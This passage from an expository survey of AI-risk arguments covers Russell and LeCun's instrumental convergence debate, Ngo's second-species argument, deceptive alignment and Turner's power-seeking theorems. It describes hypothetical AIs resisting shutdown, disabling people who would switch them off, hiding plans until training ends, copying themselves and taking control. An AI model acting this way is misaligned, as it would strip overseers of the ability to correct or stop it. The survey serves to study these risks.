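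### LeCun, Zador and Pinker object

In 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published the article "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discussed the article with them on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

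Russell answered with a simple model. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The best strategy is to press the button, even if the risk of interruption is tiny and nobody gave the robot any wish to survive. LeCun gave five replies:

- The robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee.
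- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- People could add new terms to the objective whenever the machine behaved badly.
- Even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

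The first reply is correct about a robot that fetches one cup of coffee, but the danger comes before the robot delivers the cup. The second and third assume that people notice what they left out of the machine's objective and that the machine lets them change it. The fourth and fifth assume that people or other machines can still overpower the machine.

Zador questioned whether disabling the person would be the robot's best strategy, since other people might retaliate. He and Russell could both be right about different cases. Suppose the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off. If disabling the person carries no risk, it raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent. If it brings a 2 per cent chance that someone else destroys the robot, success falls to 98 per cent and the robot does better by leaving the person alone. Russell's model shows that a harmless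 objective can give a machine a reason to harm people, but not how often that reason will outweigh the risks.

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, made a similar complaint about the whole discussion. He thought the participants should have argued about how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy, or that AI systems would learn to seek power.

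Russell and LeCun came closer to agreement when they discussed Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after discovering bad side effects. Russell answered that this proved his point, since the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable because the company had corrected its mistake, as societies do when they change their laws. He suggested that they really disagreed about whether people might build a dangerously powerful system whose objective they couldn't change.

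Bengio thought it reasonable to hope that people would solve the problem, but he wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but Russell was not. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, so this difference could matter even if they agreed on the odds. Bengio also worried that more intelligent agents would exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more harm, and that people would have less time to react.

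In his article, Russell answered two related objections from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker thought that fears of AI takeover projected an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replied that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a machine's personality. Pinker also expected the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with serious risks. Russell pointed out that the Chernobyl disaster had happened despite such a culture, and that a safety culture works only when people identify possible failures and try to prevent them. This is a good answer to the suggestion that people should stop drawing attention to AI risk, but it leaves open Pinker's more hopeful possibility that engineers will fix the problem once people have raised the alarm.

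### The cancer cure and language models

In an example from Russell's book, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a future system would take an instruction so literally. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the work, it refused, explaining that this would cause unnecessary harm. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico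 Kirk-Giannini had argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

This is a strong reply to the literal version of Russell's example. Garfinkel had already doubted that developers would build machines that took commands such as "make us happy" literally, and the behavior of language models has since supported his view. People can now give a machine instructions in ordinary words and reasonably expect it to infer much of what they left unsaid.

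A machine can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a fraudster may understand a customer's wishes and use them to cheat the customer. Ord made this point in response to sceptics who joked that the dangerous AI would be smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted it to. In his account, the system hides its plans because it knows that people would object. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell similarly replied that the program might well understand them, but they would be "none of its concern".

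Training could produce this gap between understanding and action. In one of Thorstad's own examples, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A more intelligent agent might know that its developers wanted it to water the tomatoes, but training could still reinforce using the bucket because doing so would earn the reward. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but the answer is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had a laboratory and years of training that rewarded fast results.

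This distinction doesn't answer another of Thorstad's objections. Almost any system will be somewhat misaligned, and one that slightly overvalued green tea would be harmless. To cause an existential catastrophe, a system would have to care so little about people that it would accept disempowering them to reach its goals. Most people would find more money useful, but they don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. Russell's example assumes a machine that cares only about curing cancer quickly, so it can't show that training is likely to produce one.

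Language models therefore make Russell's problem easier but do not solve it. Developers can try to train a system to act on what it already understands about people's intentions, instead of having to write down every human value. That training still has to work, including when ignoring those intentions would earn a higher reward. Some failures could also occur even when the reward is right, a possibility Ngo examined in 2020.

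## Ngo's report from first principles, 2020

In January 2019 Ngo distinguished six arguments for worrying about AI. In September 2020 he combined several of them in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), a report of about 15,000 words. He wrote it because he thought the early arguments had little to do with modern machine learning and the recent ones were brief and scattered. Adamczewski and Garfinkel had made much the same complaint. Ngo originally meant to summarise other people's arguments, but he ended up working out most of the steps himself.

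He called the result the "second species" argument. Humans control the world more than any other species because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks this control depends on. If they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Russell's gorilla problem expresses the same worry. In a later essay, Carlsmith called the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, but "very far from airtight logic".

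Ngo tried to make it more rigorous by dividing it into four premises. He argued that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will conflict with human goals.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

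The premises don't specify how quickly this will happen or how many AIs will be involved, and neither do Carlsmith's six premises, published the following year.

### Intelligence that carries over to new tasks

Ngo distinguished two ways of building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system separately for each job, much as engineers have to find a separate way to apply electricity to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and applies them to others with little or no extra training. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next word in a text. It then achieved the best results of any system on several language tests without being trained for them.

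Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful, as with self-driving cars and perhaps most medical and legal work. Running a company is harder to learn this way because a chief executive's decisions depend on the firm's culture, its competitors, the government and how all of these will change over decades, which nobody can simulate realistically. There are also far too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps to master much simpler tasks. Human executives can do the job because they reuse skills that evolution and childhood gave them for other purposes. Ngo thought AI would learn to run companies in a similar way, and was sceptical of Drexler's view that separate systems could do all such work.

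Ngo counts a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms all of humanity working together without help from other advanced AI. He thought this was clearly possible in principle. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and an artificial network can be far larger than a brain. Evolution has also had little time to improve people's ability at mathematics and other skills that matter most in modern life.

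More computing power, better algorithms and better data drive AI progress already. Ngo added three influences that would become much stronger once AI reached human level:

- **Copying.** Training an AI costs far more than running it, so its owner could afford many copies. The copies could divide up a problem too large for any one of them.
- **Shared learning.** Human civilisation developed over the last ten thousand years because people learned from one another. AIs might be much better at this than people are.
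- **Recursive improvement.** AIs could improve the methods for training their successors, which could improve those methods further.

Earlier writers had often imagined recursive improvement as a machine rewriting its own code. Ngo thought this described neural networks poorly, because they get nearly all of their abilities from training. Even a superintelligent network would find it hard to improve itself by editing its own connections, just as a surgeon would find it hard to make someone cleverer by operating on their brain. It would more likely design a better training method and train again, which might take a lot of computing power, and people could still be doing some of the work. Ngo nevertheless expected recursive improvement to become the main cause of progress eventually, because AIs would do most AI research.

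The first premise doesn't require this feedback to be explosive. If each generation of AI helped only a little with the next, copying and larger networks could still produce a superintelligence, though it would take longer. The classic argument relied on a rapid intelligence explosion to explain how one system would get far ahead of everyone else, whereas Ngo treats it as one of several ways AI might surpass people.

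Ngo also thought recursive improvement gave some reason for optimism. An AI that wanted its successor to share its goals would first have to solve many of the problems safety researchers were working on, so people might solve them before a misaligned AI could safely improve itself. A reader objected that wanting to solve a problem doesn't make it easier. If the problem is simple, the AI might solve it quickly, and if it is hard for the AI, people will probably find it hard too. This obstacle helps people only if they are better than the AI at this kind of research, or if they started much earlier.

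### Six traits of a goal-directed system

A very intelligent system might have no interest in power, so the third part of *AGI safety from first principles* considers three ways AIs could end up with it. They could seek power as a means to something else, seek it for its own sake, or receive it from people without aiming for it. Ngo concentrated on the first, which relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He pointed out that the thesis implies danger only when a system has goals large enough to benefit from power and is willing to go to extremes to get it.

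He also distinguished what a system's designers select it to do from the goals the system itself has. Evolution gave insects instincts that let them build complicated societies, but no insect is trying to build a society. Similarly, a program could trade shares extremely well and make its owners very powerful without any concept of how its trades affect the world.

The usual theories didn't help him decide which systems have goals of their own. Decision theorists describe an agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But almost any behaviour fits some utility function. A stone that lies still is maximising one that gives 1 for lying still and 0 for moving. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating something as having goals whenever this helps to predict its behaviour, but that works only for someone who already has a good idea of what the goals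 are. Ngo instead listed six abilities that together make a system goal-directed:

| Trait | What the system does | What a system that lacks it might be like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever breaks a question into smaller questions |
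| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows fixed rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A group of AIs whose members want different things |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan made by others but not rethink it |

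Each trait comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Bostrom's superintelligence has all six. The content of an AI's goals also matters. Ngo thought that a highly goal-directed AI might never seek influence if it wanted to remain subordinate to people.

He doubted that these traits would appear automatically as systems became more intelligent. He thought a system would develop them only if training selected for them. He could imagine a language model that answered questions no person could but had none of the six. His evidence included Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard are often easy for AI, and the reverse. Scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than something as deeply rooted in people as having desires.

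Ngo gave two main reasons why developers might produce goal-directed systems anyway. First, an agent in a complicated environment usually scores better if it thinks about the distant effects of its actions, so training there would reward goal-directedness. Second, goal-directed agents would be more useful. A system that wanted to help its users understand the world could find ways to do so that it hadn't been taught, so companies would have a reason to prefer it to one that merely answered questions accurately.

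The later history of language models fits both sides of this reasoning. They learned to answer a wide range of questions by predicting text, and companies then trained them to work as agents because agents are worth more to customers. But an agent that can spend a day writing software doesn't necessarily have goals about anything that happens after it finishes. The second premise requires large-scale goals, which are harder to explain.

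Ngo thought AIs could develop large-scale goals through generalisation, even though developers can't run training tasks that last for decades or cover the whole world. Evolution never selected people for caring about events several centuries ahead, yet some people devote their lives to influencing such events. Similarly, an AI that had always earned rewards by gathering resources in a small simulation might learn the goal of gathering as many as possible, then apply it to the much larger real world.

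One reader thought Ngo was ignoring Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into computers to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question in mathematics. Even this modest goal gives the machine a reason to seize everything. Ngo replied that the example leaves out what it means to "give" a machine a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for solving mathematical problems, and all it can do during training is think. It might learn the goal of solving them by any available means, which would give it a reason to take over the solar system, or the goal of solving them by thinking, which would not.

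Ngo gave the example of someone who wants a coffee and could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives. Most people don't do this, even when they can easily afford it, because their goal is simply to get a coffee, not to make the chance of getting one as high as possible. AIs might treat all of their goals in the same limited way. Ngo was unsure which kind of goal training would produce, but he thought the limited kind was more natural for tasks such as managing a particular factory.

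Another reader noticed that Garfinkel had identified the same gap in the classic argument, which doesn't explain why people would build agents with large-scale goals. Ngo agreed, although Garfinkel's work had not inspired this part of the report.

A critic raised the more troubling possibility that someone could attach a system without goals to one that has them. For example, a mediocre trading program could ask a superintelligent question-answering system what to buy. If that worked, avoiding goal-directed training would provide less safety than Ngo's account suggests. The combined system could still fall short of his second premise if the trading program's goal were small in scale.

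### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Like Christiano, Ngo was concerned with intent alignment. He worried less about machines that misunderstand their instructions than about machines that understand what people want and don't care. Russell and Ord had described such machines too, but they mostly blamed rewards that leave out part of what people value. Ngo's third premise also draws on a failure that can occur even when the reward captures everything people value.

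*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) had described it and introduced the term mesa-optimisation. Training searches for network settings that earn a high score. If the network also searches for plans of its own, nothing guarantees that the two searches have the same objective. The paper therefore divided alignment into two problems: outer alignment, which means choosing a reward that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt the goal behind that reward. In the terms used so far, objective misspecification is a failure of outer alignment and goal misgeneralisation is a failure of inner alignment.

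Suppose developers want a robot that finds its way out of buildings. They train it in 1,000 simulated mazes and give it one point each time it reaches an exit. This reward matches exactly what they want, but every exit in the simulation happens to have a green sign above it. A robot whose goal is to reach exits scores 1,000, and so does one whose goal is to reach green signs, so training doesn't favor the first over the second. If the second robot is used in a building with a green sign above a cupboard, it will plan an efficient route to the cupboard.

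The developers could have prevented this by moving the sign in some of the mazes. If it hung somewhere else in 50 of them, the sign-seeking robot would score only 950 and training would favour the exit-seeking one. But the developers would have had to think of the difference between exits and signs beforehand. A system that acts in the wider world could confuse its intended goal with many other things, and its developers would have to separate the goal from each of them.

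The example also shows a limit to Garfinkel's argument that developers would notice bad goals through the bad behaviour they cause, since the robot behaves perfectly in all 1,000 mazes. Hubinger and colleagues described a worse case, which they called deceptive alignment, in which a treacherous turn could arise from ordinary machine learning. A system with the wrong goal might understand that it is in training and that its developers will change it if it behaves badly. If it cares about what happens after training, it has a reason to behave well until the threat of change has passed.

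Ngo thought that how often systems learn the wrong goal would depend on whether means such as gathering resources are useful during training, and on how complicated those means are compared with the intended goal. If gathering resources helps in nearly every training task, training constantly reinforces it, and it is much simpler to learn than "help people in ways they would approve of." The system might therefore come to value resources for their own sake, much as some people value power beyond its usefulness.

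This is a better argument than counting possible goals, because it concerns how developers train AI. It answers Garfinkel's example of the aeroplane windows by giving a reason why training might favour a dangerous design. But it depends on choices that developers can change, such as whether training tasks reward gathering resources. Ngo also had no measurements of how strong the effect would be. Language models weaken the point about complexity, since they already represent what people want in detail before developers begin to train them with rewards.

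Ngo concluded that developers should treat a reward as a tool for shaping a system's motivations, not as a statement of what they want, and should judge it by the motivations it produces. A reward that described human values perfectly could still be bad if systems learned the wrong motivations from it.

Ngo had reservations about Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a system that searches, which requires a goal "explicitly represented within the system". He asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. They also did not distinguish a simple search procedure from a planner like a person. One reader thought Ngo's six traits merely hid the same difficulty, because a system that compares outcomes must have something to compare them by. Ngo admitted that he didn't know how much his version improved on theirs.

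### Two ways to lose control

Intelligence and bad goals don't automatically lead to power. Ngo observed that a modern person sent back to the Stone Age would know far more than anyone else there, but would probably not take over the world. He considered two kinds of disaster in which AIs might manage to do so.

In the first scenario, which Ngo took from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single AI makes technological breakthroughs largely on its own and uses them to seize control. In the second, which he took from Christiano, many AIs gain influence through companies and institutions until people can't recover from a failure involving all the AIs. Only the first scenario requires one system to develop fast enough to keep sole use of its breakthroughs, so the fourth premise could be true even if no AI ever gained a decisive strategic advantage.

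*AGI safety from first principles* lists four factors in its conclusion: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, the constraints on their deployment, and human cooperation. Which disaster is more likely, and whether people can avoid both, depends on these factors.

Recursive improvement mainly affects speed. If each improvement sped up the next, people would have little time to react. Even if the gains shrank and people had longer, the other three factors could still go badly.

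A transparent system is one whose thinking people can understand well enough to predict what it will do. Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, whereas neuroscientists can't examine a brain that completely, but the networks also change much faster than brains. Watching a system's behaviour is a poor substitute for understanding its thinking. Whenever a system thinks of betraying people, it might also see that the betrayal would fail. It would then make no clumsy attempts that could alert anyone, even if its intelligence had increased gradually.

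The visitor to the Stone Age would also be stuck in one body, with no quick way of travelling or sending messages, whereas a misaligned AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers. Developers could run their systems only on secure machines and let them take only approved actions, but Ngo expected competition to push companies towards giving almost everyone an AI assistant. He was not optimistic that people would cooperate to stop this, since they had failed to deal with global warming, which is easier to measure and gets worse gradually. Cooperation would be easier if AI took decades to pass human level and weaker systems misbehaved in obvious ways.

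Ngo thought people needed to keep control only until they had aligned AIs that were better than humans at safety and governance research. Those AIs could then help with their successors, so people didn't have to learn how to control arbitrarily intelligent machines.

### How confident Ngo was

Ngo's argument had four premises: people would build superintelligent AI, the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals, those goals would be misaligned, and the misaligned agents would gain control. He was most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, third and second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He gave no figures with this ranking, but if the probabilities were, for example, 90, 60, 70 and 80 per cent for the first to fourth premises, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30 per cent.

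Ngo worried that he had reasoned about AI goals too much as if AIs were people, but he saw no good alternative. People expect AI to matter because human intelligence changed the world. But intelligence did this together with a drive to survive and prosper, so predicting what AIs will do requires asking what will motivate them.

Ngo kept Christiano's story about systems that seek influence but gave little weight to his story about measurement. He grouped it with other changes to the structure of society, and thought nobody had yet studied closely enough how such changes could do lasting harm. He also disagreed in part with Garfinkel, who thought a risk of 1 per cent or less justified a lot of work. Ngo warned against saying that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1 per cent. If the chance is that low, he wrote, the field's ideas probably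 contain basic confusions, which someone should clear up first.

Readers in the field mostly welcomed the report. One called it the full explanation they would have written themselves if they had had a huge amount of time. Another thought it had left out deliberate misuse of AI, which Ngo had acknowledged as a separate danger.

### What Ngo revised in 2022

By 2022 Ngo was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. He discussed the report with Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, and said he was moving away from the term "mesa-optimiser" and from a clean division between inner and outer alignment. The division had cleared up a lot of confusion when it was new, but it encouraged people to imagine that a system either follows its reward completely or ignores it once training is over. Ngo expected real systems to fall in between.

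He now used "aligned" to mean roughly obedient and "misaligned" to mean roughly power-seeking. This makes the third premise more specific, since an AI with slightly unusual preferences would no longer count as misaligned. It also makes the premise harder to establish, because the premise now includes part of what the argument has to show.

Ngo still expected a noticeable build-up to AGI, though it might last only a couple of years. He thought systems would first do well at tasks that take minutes or hours, and only later at tasks that take months. He thought going from week-long tasks to two-month tasks might be about as hard as going from day-long tasks to week-long ones. Filan asked whether a company whose AI could plan a year ahead might matter far more than rivals whose AIs could plan only a month or two ahead, and Ngo agreed. So on his view, one developer could gain a large advantage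 even if progress was gradual.

Ngo had also debated Yudkowsky by then, and accepted more of Yudkowsky's case than readers of the debate might have expected. A capable AI is useful because it constantly works out intermediate steps towards a goal. Asking it never to treat people as one of those steps requires an exception to that ability, and Ngo agreed that this becomes harder as the ability grows. He disagreed about systems only somewhat better than people. He argued that evolution made humans good at fighting and gathering resources but not especially good at mathematics or alignment research, so AIs might surpass people at research before they surpass them at seeking power.

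Filan objected that good safety research requires skilful planning and a detailed understanding of people, which might already be a dangerous combination. Ngo accepted that this was a reason not to hand the whole problem to an AI and wait for an answer. He hoped that better supervision would be enough, but could not name a specific proposal he thought would work.

Ngo gave dogs as an example of why a system might not learn the most extreme way to earn its reward. In simplified terms, breeding rewards dogs for anything that makes people keep more dogs, and a dog that took over the world could make people do so. Dogs don't want to take over the world because breeding never pushed their motivations in that direction. The comparison supports his view that people should study what training actually reinforces. It is less reassuring about AIs that, unlike dogs, can understand how their rewards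 work.

Later in 2022 Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann rewrote the argument for machine-learning researchers in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They started from how developers were training the most capable models, first to predict data and then with human feedback. Such a model could learn that it is in training and how people judge it, and use that knowledge to earn rewards for work that only looks good. It could also learn goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and then seek power to achieve them. Self-awareness, one of six traits in the 2020 report, had become central to explaining why developers might not notice a problem.

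## The power-seeking theorems: what they prove and what they do not

Alexander Turner had complained that Russell, LeCun and the others never asked how often seeking power would be a machine's best strategy. He worked on that question as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many simple environments, most possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. Turner and his colleagues first posted the paper in December 2019, and a later version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

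A proof of instrumental convergence was especially valuable to people who no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In Bostrom's version of the argument, a single system with a bad goal could do all the damage, but in Christiano's, many systems from different companies end up working against people. That requires an explanation of why systems with different goals would do the same thing, and instrumental convergence could provide one at any speed of development. But Bostrom had supported the thesis mainly with examples, and Pinker thought such fears projected human drives onto machines. Thorstad suggests that theorists turned to formal proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people.

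### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number for each step it spends there. The theorems assume finitely many states and an agent that always knows which one it is in.

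A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward after discounting.

Suppose a robot starts in a lobby with two buttons. One shuts it down, leaving it in the state Off forever. The other opens a corridor, from which it must go to a workshop, a library or a garden and stay there. If the robot shuts down and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it spends one step in the lobby and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted steps in Off. These discounted visit counts are the policy's visit distribution. If the reward is 0.2 per step in the lobby and 0.5 per step in Off, the policy's total discounted reward is 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7. Turner and colleagues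 represent the agent's options in a state as the set of visit distributions available from it.

### A definition of power

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they draw a reward function at random, calculate how well an optimal agent could do from that state, and average the result over all possible draws:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

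Here *R* is the reward function, *V*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn under *R* starting from state *s*, and E is the average over draws. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent collects the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. For example, a robot that moves to a room worth 0.5 and stays there forever earns 4.5 after discounting at 0.9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5.

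Suppose that every state's reward is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that the robot doesn't discount, so only its long-run average reward matters. Once the robot is off, it has no choices, so the POWER of Off is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the corridor it can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of three draws is 3/4 on average, so the POWER of the corridor is 3/4.

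In the lobby, the robot should shut down only if Off has the highest reward of the four places where it could end up, which happens one time in four. It usually stays on because the highest reward is more likely to be in one of the three rooms than at Off, not because it has any wish to survive.

### What "most goals" means

Those figures depend on how the rewards were drawn. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any set of rewards, so they counted permutations, the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. If the four end states are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, there are 24 permutations. Six assign the 10 to Off and so favour shutdown, while the other 18 favour staying on.

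Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for most reward functions, written ≥most, if at least as many permutations favour it as favour the other, and if this is true whatever rewards we start with. The two main results are:

1. **More options bring more POWER.** If the options at state *s* contain a copy of the options at state *s*′, then POWER(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER(*s*′, γ). One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first.
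2. **Optimal agents tend to end up where there are more options.** Suppose an agent doesn't discount and can end up in either of two separate sets of long-run outcomes, *D* and *D*′. If *D* contains a copy of *D*′, then P(*D*) ≥most P(*D*′), where P is the probability that an optimal policy leads to an outcome in that set.

The proof takes each permutation that assigns the 10 to Off and swaps the rewards of Off and the workshop. The robot then does best by staying on. Different permutations give different results after the swap, so at least as many permutations favour staying on as favour shutdown. In this example the actual ratio is three to one, because the swap also works with the library or the garden.

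The discount rate also matters. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare Off with the corridor, and with random rewards it would shut down half the time. Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate, but that result requires a closer match between the two sets of options.

It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. An appendix describes a choice between two routes. The first leads to a state with access to three final outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, and the second leads to a state with access to only two of those outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. The second route is still optimal two times in three, because the first is a detour unless the best outcome is the one that only it reaches.

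### From the theorem to AI risk

The theorem counters the objection that only a humanlike drive could make a machine resist shutdown, but it falls short of an argument for AI risk in at least three ways.

The theorems describe optimal agents, while real systems have to learn what to do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They give an example in which a state offers valuable options that an agent could reach only by finding two particular actions among an astronomical number of others. A real agent would probably never find them, and would have more practical power in another state.

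The theorem also counts reward functions without estimating which of them training will produce. Garfinkel had used his example of aeroplane windows to object to this kind of reasoning. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, since developers try to specify good rewards. But they say it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage an agent to seek power in harmful ways.

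Finally, a robot can avoid shutdown without taking power away from anyone. The lobby contains no people, and the formula for POWER does not measure how the robot's choices affect anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they did not prove this. They wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking POWER would disempower others.

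Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drew much stronger conclusions. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also estimated about a 70 per cent chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless AI research changed course. The theorems support only part of this. The prediction also requires that taking over the world be a good way for the AI to keep its options open, and the 70 per cent estimate depends on which objectives real systems will have.

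### Agents that are not optimal

A month later, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a similar result can hold even when agents aren't optimal. They considered any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to outcome A corresponds to *n* different settings that lead to B, with no overlaps, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B. This strengthens the original theorem, which only guaranteed that at least as many permutations would favour the larger set.

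They illustrate retargetability with a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and survival is best in the other four. A procedure that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing these values doesn't change what it does.

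Retargetability may increase as AI improves. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, explored too poorly to find its way out, so no reward could train it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to respond to a far wider range of rewards. They speculated that, for most reward settings, sufficiently capable training methods would produce agents that seek power in the real world.

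This closes much of the gap between optimal agents and real ones, but it doesn't show which settings developers will choose. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's own examples, even a procedure with no goals fits the theorem. It ignores its rewards and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random, and it tends to survive because two of the three involve survival.

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli also cautioned that they were using "reward function" somewhat loosely when they implied that it describes a trained agent's goals. They cited an essay Turner had written that year, which argued that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily make it pursue reward afterwards. A theorem about the best way to maximise a reward may therefore be of little use for predicting how a system trained with that reward behaves. They also described cases in which their results would be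 no cause for concern. For instance, if a map-making robot had good goals, people might want it to prevent its own deactivation.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar, both then at DeepMind, tried to bring training into the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that an agent learns some goal during training, which may differ from the intended one. They then considered the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

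Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

A goal can assign any reward to states that never came up in training without changing how the agent behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar therefore permuted the rewards of those states, much as in the original proof. In their scenario, an agent in a new situation can either shut down or go on to any of *n* states that it could keep revisiting. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 training-compatible goals. That is at least 75 per cent with three such states, and at least 99 per cent with 99.

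This result assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks that goal at random from the compatible set. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Of these, the random choice of goal is the hardest to accept. It assumes that how much the agent values each unfamiliar state is random and unrelated to anything it has learned. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it didn't value unfamiliar states at random. It kept running to the end of the level, as it had in training. If other agents also extend familiar habits to new situations, how they respond to shutdown will depend more on which habits they learned than on how many new states they can reach.

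### Thorstad's objections

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad examines whether the original theorem can support the claim that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He thinks the argument requires many intelligent agents to be likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He doubts this for informal reasons to do with how developers train real systems, and he also makes three objections to the mathematics.

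He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. It explains why people might be unable to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. An agent that wanted to save whales would also have more POWER in Turner's sense if it stayed on, and it might use that power only to save whales.

A defender can reply that the two questions overlap. A system that has reason to stay on, like Russell's coffee robot, also has reason to stop people who try to shut it down. But it could do so by hiding or by persuading them to wait, and neither requires disempowering humanity. To predict something worse, the defender needs to know the system's other options and how much weight its objective gives to the harm.

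Thorstad then supposes that developers replace the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

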